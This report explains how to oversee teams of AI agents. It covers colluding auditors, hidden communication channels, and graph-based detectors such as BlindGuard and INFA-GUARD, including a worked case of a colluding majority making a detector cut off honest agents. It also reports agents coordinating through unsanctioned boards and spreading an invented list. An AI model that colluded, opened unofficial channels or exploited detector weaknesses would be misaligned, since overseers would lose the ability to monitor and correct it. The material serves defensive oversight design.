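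The main drawback of a common board is the amount of reading. If nine auditors each post one message per round, each has eight messages to read, for a total of 72. With three boards of three auditors each, the total is 18. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a single board can fill an agent's context with irrelevant conversation, which lowers performance even in models that accept long inputs. Some conversations may also need to stay partly private, for example when agents on one platform serve different customers.

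Terrarium shows that fully logged communication is practical, but not that it reduces collusion. A shared board lets a coalition reach every possible recruit and lets its members see who has broken a pact. The log helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff could have read the unsanctioned boards in the company's systems weeks before it shut them down.

Agents must also have no easier way to communicate than through monitored channels. Reid and colleagues suggest enforcing this with a list of permitted destinations. They also recommend replacing free text between agents with forms with fixed fields, such as a claim number, a date and an amount. Forms leave agents less room to negotiate a pact openly, and code can check whether they are complete. But an auditor that noticed something the form's designers had not expected might have nowhere to report it.

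### Fewer edges

Removing edges doesn't necessarily make a team easier to watch. The star, the hierarchy and the chain all have eight edges, but the overseer has to watch one agent in the star, two in the hierarchy and four in the chain. Cutting one edge of the ring to make a chain reduces the number only from five to four.

An overseer can separate two colluders more easily in a sparse graph. It has to cut one channel to separate two outer auditors in the star, two in the ring, and eight in the complete graph, because the other seven auditors could relay messages. The independent paths that help honest agents outvote a liar therefore also help colluders stay in touch, if other agents forward their messages.

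Jing and colleagues suggest that separating agents' memories and privileges, and monitoring the graph, may be more durable than generic prompt filtering. Their survey cites such designs but no test comparing the approaches. Separate memories would stop the nine auditors from leaving notes for one another in a common store, but each auditor would also lose access to useful facts the others had found.

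### Comparing the actual graph with the intended one

To find unofficial channels, an overseer can log every file, board and message queue that agents can reach, and draw an edge whenever one agent reads something that another wrote. In a star of nine auditors, 28 of the 36 possible pairs should have no direct edge, so an edge linking any of those pairs is a reason to look closer. Many such edges will be harmless, for example when one auditor corrects a typo in a shared instruction file.

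Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers a view of how information flows between agents, and describe a case that shows why a log of messages isn't enough. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as though it were the list, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents did this by mistake, but a coalition's plan could spread through a file in the same way.

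*Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, from October 2026, tested how well a program can infer a team's graph from its logs. The program replaces the agents' names with neutral labels, and a language model then lists up to 24 relations between agents and cites evidence for each. Ordinary code rejects relations that the evidence does not support. A model and a set of rules then choose one of four shapes based on the remaining relations, though the program can return no answer.

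The answer matched the shape that the developers had declared in 798 of 851 logs, or 93.8%. But each of the three software frameworks in this set used only one shape, so the program may partly have recognised the framework. When all the logs came from a single framework, accuracy fell to 76.5%:

| Shape declared by the developers | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Centralised (a star) | 89.2% |
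| Layered (work passes from stage to stage) | 87.3% |
| Decentralised | 72.5% |
| Shared message pool (a board) | 56.9% |

Boards were the hardest to identify, which is unfortunate because isolated agents in the OpenAI incidents coordinated through them. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct classifications. In logs from the ChatDev framework, the program sometimes classified a chain as centralised because the first agent had taken a stronger coordinating role than the design specified, so that agent may have become a hub.

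An overseer needs to see the individual edges of the communication graph to expose two colluders. Its general shape would not reveal them, because a star with one unofficial channel between two outer auditors would still look like a star.

A team's shape may be more useful for finding ordinary failures. In the 851 logs, layered teams tended to withhold or ignore information, centralised teams had more trouble checking results, and teams with a board tended to drift from the specification or contradict themselves. Giving a small model the team's shape and the usual rate of each type of failure in such teams raised its diagnostic score from 0.173 to 0.350, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 0.372 to 0.399.

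In a second set of logs, with planted faults and different software, the small model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321, so some of the larger gain on the first set may have come from learning how particular frameworks fail. The results still suggest where an overseer with limited time could look first, such as the final check in a star and the handoffs in a chain.

### Detectors that use the graph

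A monitor model can read messages for open planning, as the one in *Colosseum* did. Graph-based detectors instead look for agents whose messages differ from those of the rest of the team. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, designed one that needs no examples of real attacks:

1. A language model turns each agent's response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
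2. A small neural network combines this vector with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team.
3. During training, the researchers use only normal conversations. They add random noise to some agents' vectors to imitate attackers, and train the network to place normal agents close together and altered ones far away.
4. In use, the detector ranks agents by how little they resemble the team on average, and cuts the channels of those at the top of the list.

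The tests used teams running GPT-4o-mini, with three compromised agents in each team. The table shows averages calculated from six published tests covering misleading prompts, false memories and tool misuse. Attack success is roughly the share of agents that gave a wrong or harmful response after three rounds. The last column shows how often the detector would rank a random attacker above a random honest agent; guessing would give 50%.

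| Graph | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with BlindGuard | Attacker ranked above honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 33.1% | 13.5% | 83.6% |
| Chain | 31.2% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Random | 31.0% | 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Tree | 26.6% | 13.4% | 75.6% |

Miao and colleagues found that detection was most accurate in the star, but with the detector running, attack success was nearly the same in the star, chain and tree. They did not test a ring or a complete graph.

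An older detector, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled attacks and was better than BlindGuard at finding the kinds it was trained on. On a new kind of attack, its ranking score was 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. An overseer who cannot predict what a coalition will do has reason to prefer a detector trained on normal behaviour.

Collusion is a more basic problem for this method because the detector looks for agents that differ from the rest of the team. Suppose six of the nine auditors collude, and the similarity between two auditors is 0.9 if they are on the same side and 0.3 if they are not. Counting each auditor's similarity to itself as 1, a colluder's average similarity to the team is 0.71 and an honest auditor's is 0.51, so the detector would cut off the three honest auditors.

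### False alarms, especially about hubs

The main BlindGuard tests made detection easier because every team had exactly three attackers and the detector always flagged three agents, so it didn't need to estimate the number of attackers. Whenever it missed an attacker, it also cut off an honest agent. When Miao and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead, attack success in the star rose from 22.0% to 27.0% in one test and from 9.3% to 15.7% in another, but it hardly changed in the chain and the tree.

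In teams with no attackers, the detector barely affected accuracy. Every agent in these tests answered the same question, so a team could lose an honest member without losing much accuracy. But the nine auditors each have their own invoices, so cutting off an honest one would leave its invoices unchecked.

False alarms about a hub matter most, but there is very little evidence about how common they are. Miao and colleagues describe one case where the detector wrongly flagged an honest hub. Cutting off the hub helped, because an outer agent had already sent it a wrong answer and the hub could no longer pass that answer on. In a working star, cutting off the hub after a false alarm would stop the team. A hub that merges reports may also write differently from the agents that produce them, which could make it look suspicious.

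Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, try to avoid cutting channels. Their detector distinguishes attackers from honest agents that attackers have misled. The defence then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates most trustworthy and uses a language model to rewrite the misled agents' replies. In random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents, it reduced average attack success across five tests from 44.8% to 10.6%. The defence used 7% to 9% more tokens. Without a defence, attacks succeeded more often in these tests than in the BlindGuard tests, so the results do not show which detector is better.

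Zhou and colleagues also report lower attack success in chains, trees and stars, but they pool the three shapes, so their results do not show whether the detector works better in a star than in a chain. They do not report how often the detector falsely flags hubs.

The detection method relies on the fact that false information must have a source. If an agent seems misled but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the detector may discard the alarm or flag a neighbour as the source. In a star, this rule can turn a false alarm about an outer agent into one about the hub. Suppose the detector has correctly identified one outer auditor as an attacker and then wrongly marks another as misled. They are only two edges apart, too close for the detector to discard the second alarm. The second auditor's only neighbour is the hub, so the detector flags the hub.

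If the hub is labeled an attacker, its replacement keeps the hub's channels but gets another agent's role, memory and tools. The star network would stay connected, but the new hub might not be able to do the old hub's job.

The rule also depends on knowing the actual graph. If two auditors on opposite sides of a ring use an unofficial channel, the detector may dismiss a correct alarm or accuse an innocent neighbour. A company should therefore look for unofficial channels before it relies on this kind of detector.

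### Checking what agents do

Readable messages may carry a hidden meaning, so an overseer has to check agents' actions as well as their words. Cross-checks that bypass managers test those actions directly. The company could draw a random sample of the invoices each auditor has approved, have another auditor recheck them, and let ordinary code send the results straight to the overseer. These checks would work in any communication graph, and the two auditors would not need a channel between them. The checks prevent a single liar from controlling everything the overseer hears, as independent paths do in Dolev's theorem.

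Suppose an auditor has approved 100 invoices unread, and 10 of them are false. A random sample of 10 has a 67% chance of including at least one false invoice, and a sample of 20 has a 90% chance. One false invoice could be an honest mistake, so the overseer should compare error rates over several samples.

The checker may also be colluding. If only two auditors collude and the company picks each checker at random from the other eight, a colluder is checked by its partner one time in eight. If most of the team colludes, the checks need to come from outside the team. A different model is a better checker than another copy of the same model, but it may not be fully independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

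Agents that control resources, such as the one that held the hospital supplies in *Colosseum*, need their own checks wherever they are in the graph. Reid and colleagues recommend verifying an agent's authority each time it takes a privileged action, instead of once at the start of the task. An agent that delegates work should also pass on only the permissions the work requires.

These rules address what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent without permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent assumes that someone has approved the request. An auditor that can release payments should not do so just because a colleague says the manager agreed. The payment software should look up the approval itself, and for large sums it could require a second approval from outside the team. The second approval matters if the manager and the paying auditor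 are both in the pact, because otherwise their own valid permissions would be enough to release the payment.

Such checks cause delays, and people who have to approve too many actions may stop reading them carefully. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing agents when the work exceeds that cap. Automatic rules could handle minor, reversible actions. The company could test whether reviewers are still effective by inserting known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch.

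The Australian report collects practices from existing research and industry for organisations to choose from. It makes no policy recommendations and does not test these controls together. It warns that companies may have little reason to stop their own agents from colluding on prices, because customers bear the cost. It therefore suggests that a marketplace's common rules should require monitoring and that the operator should look for coordinated price changes across all sellers.

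### Stopping a pact once someone finds it

Cutting a channel doesn't remove what agents have already read. When Zhou and colleagues defended teams only against the original attackers, agents those attackers had misled kept spreading false claims. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for memory poisoning and 30% higher for tool attacks than when the defence also treated the misled agents. To stop a pact, an overseer may therefore have to clear the contexts of everyone who received the proposal and delete it from any shared memory. Jing and colleagues note that damage is much harder to reverse once agents share memory.

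Stopping an agent may also leave its helpers running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically from an agent to any helpers it has started, and that every agent have a time limit in case the order fails to arrive. Reviewers also need the power to revoke access and undo actions, since stopping an auditor does not recover a payment it has released.

Automatic tools can act between rounds of conversation, when a person would usually be too slow. BlindGuard added about two seconds to a three-round conversation that took roughly half a minute. Because little is known about false alarms, the safest automatic response is probably to pause the suspected agent briefly and then check its actions. Even a short pause of the hub in a star cuts the other agents off from each other, so the company should have a replacement ready before it lets a detector stop the hub.
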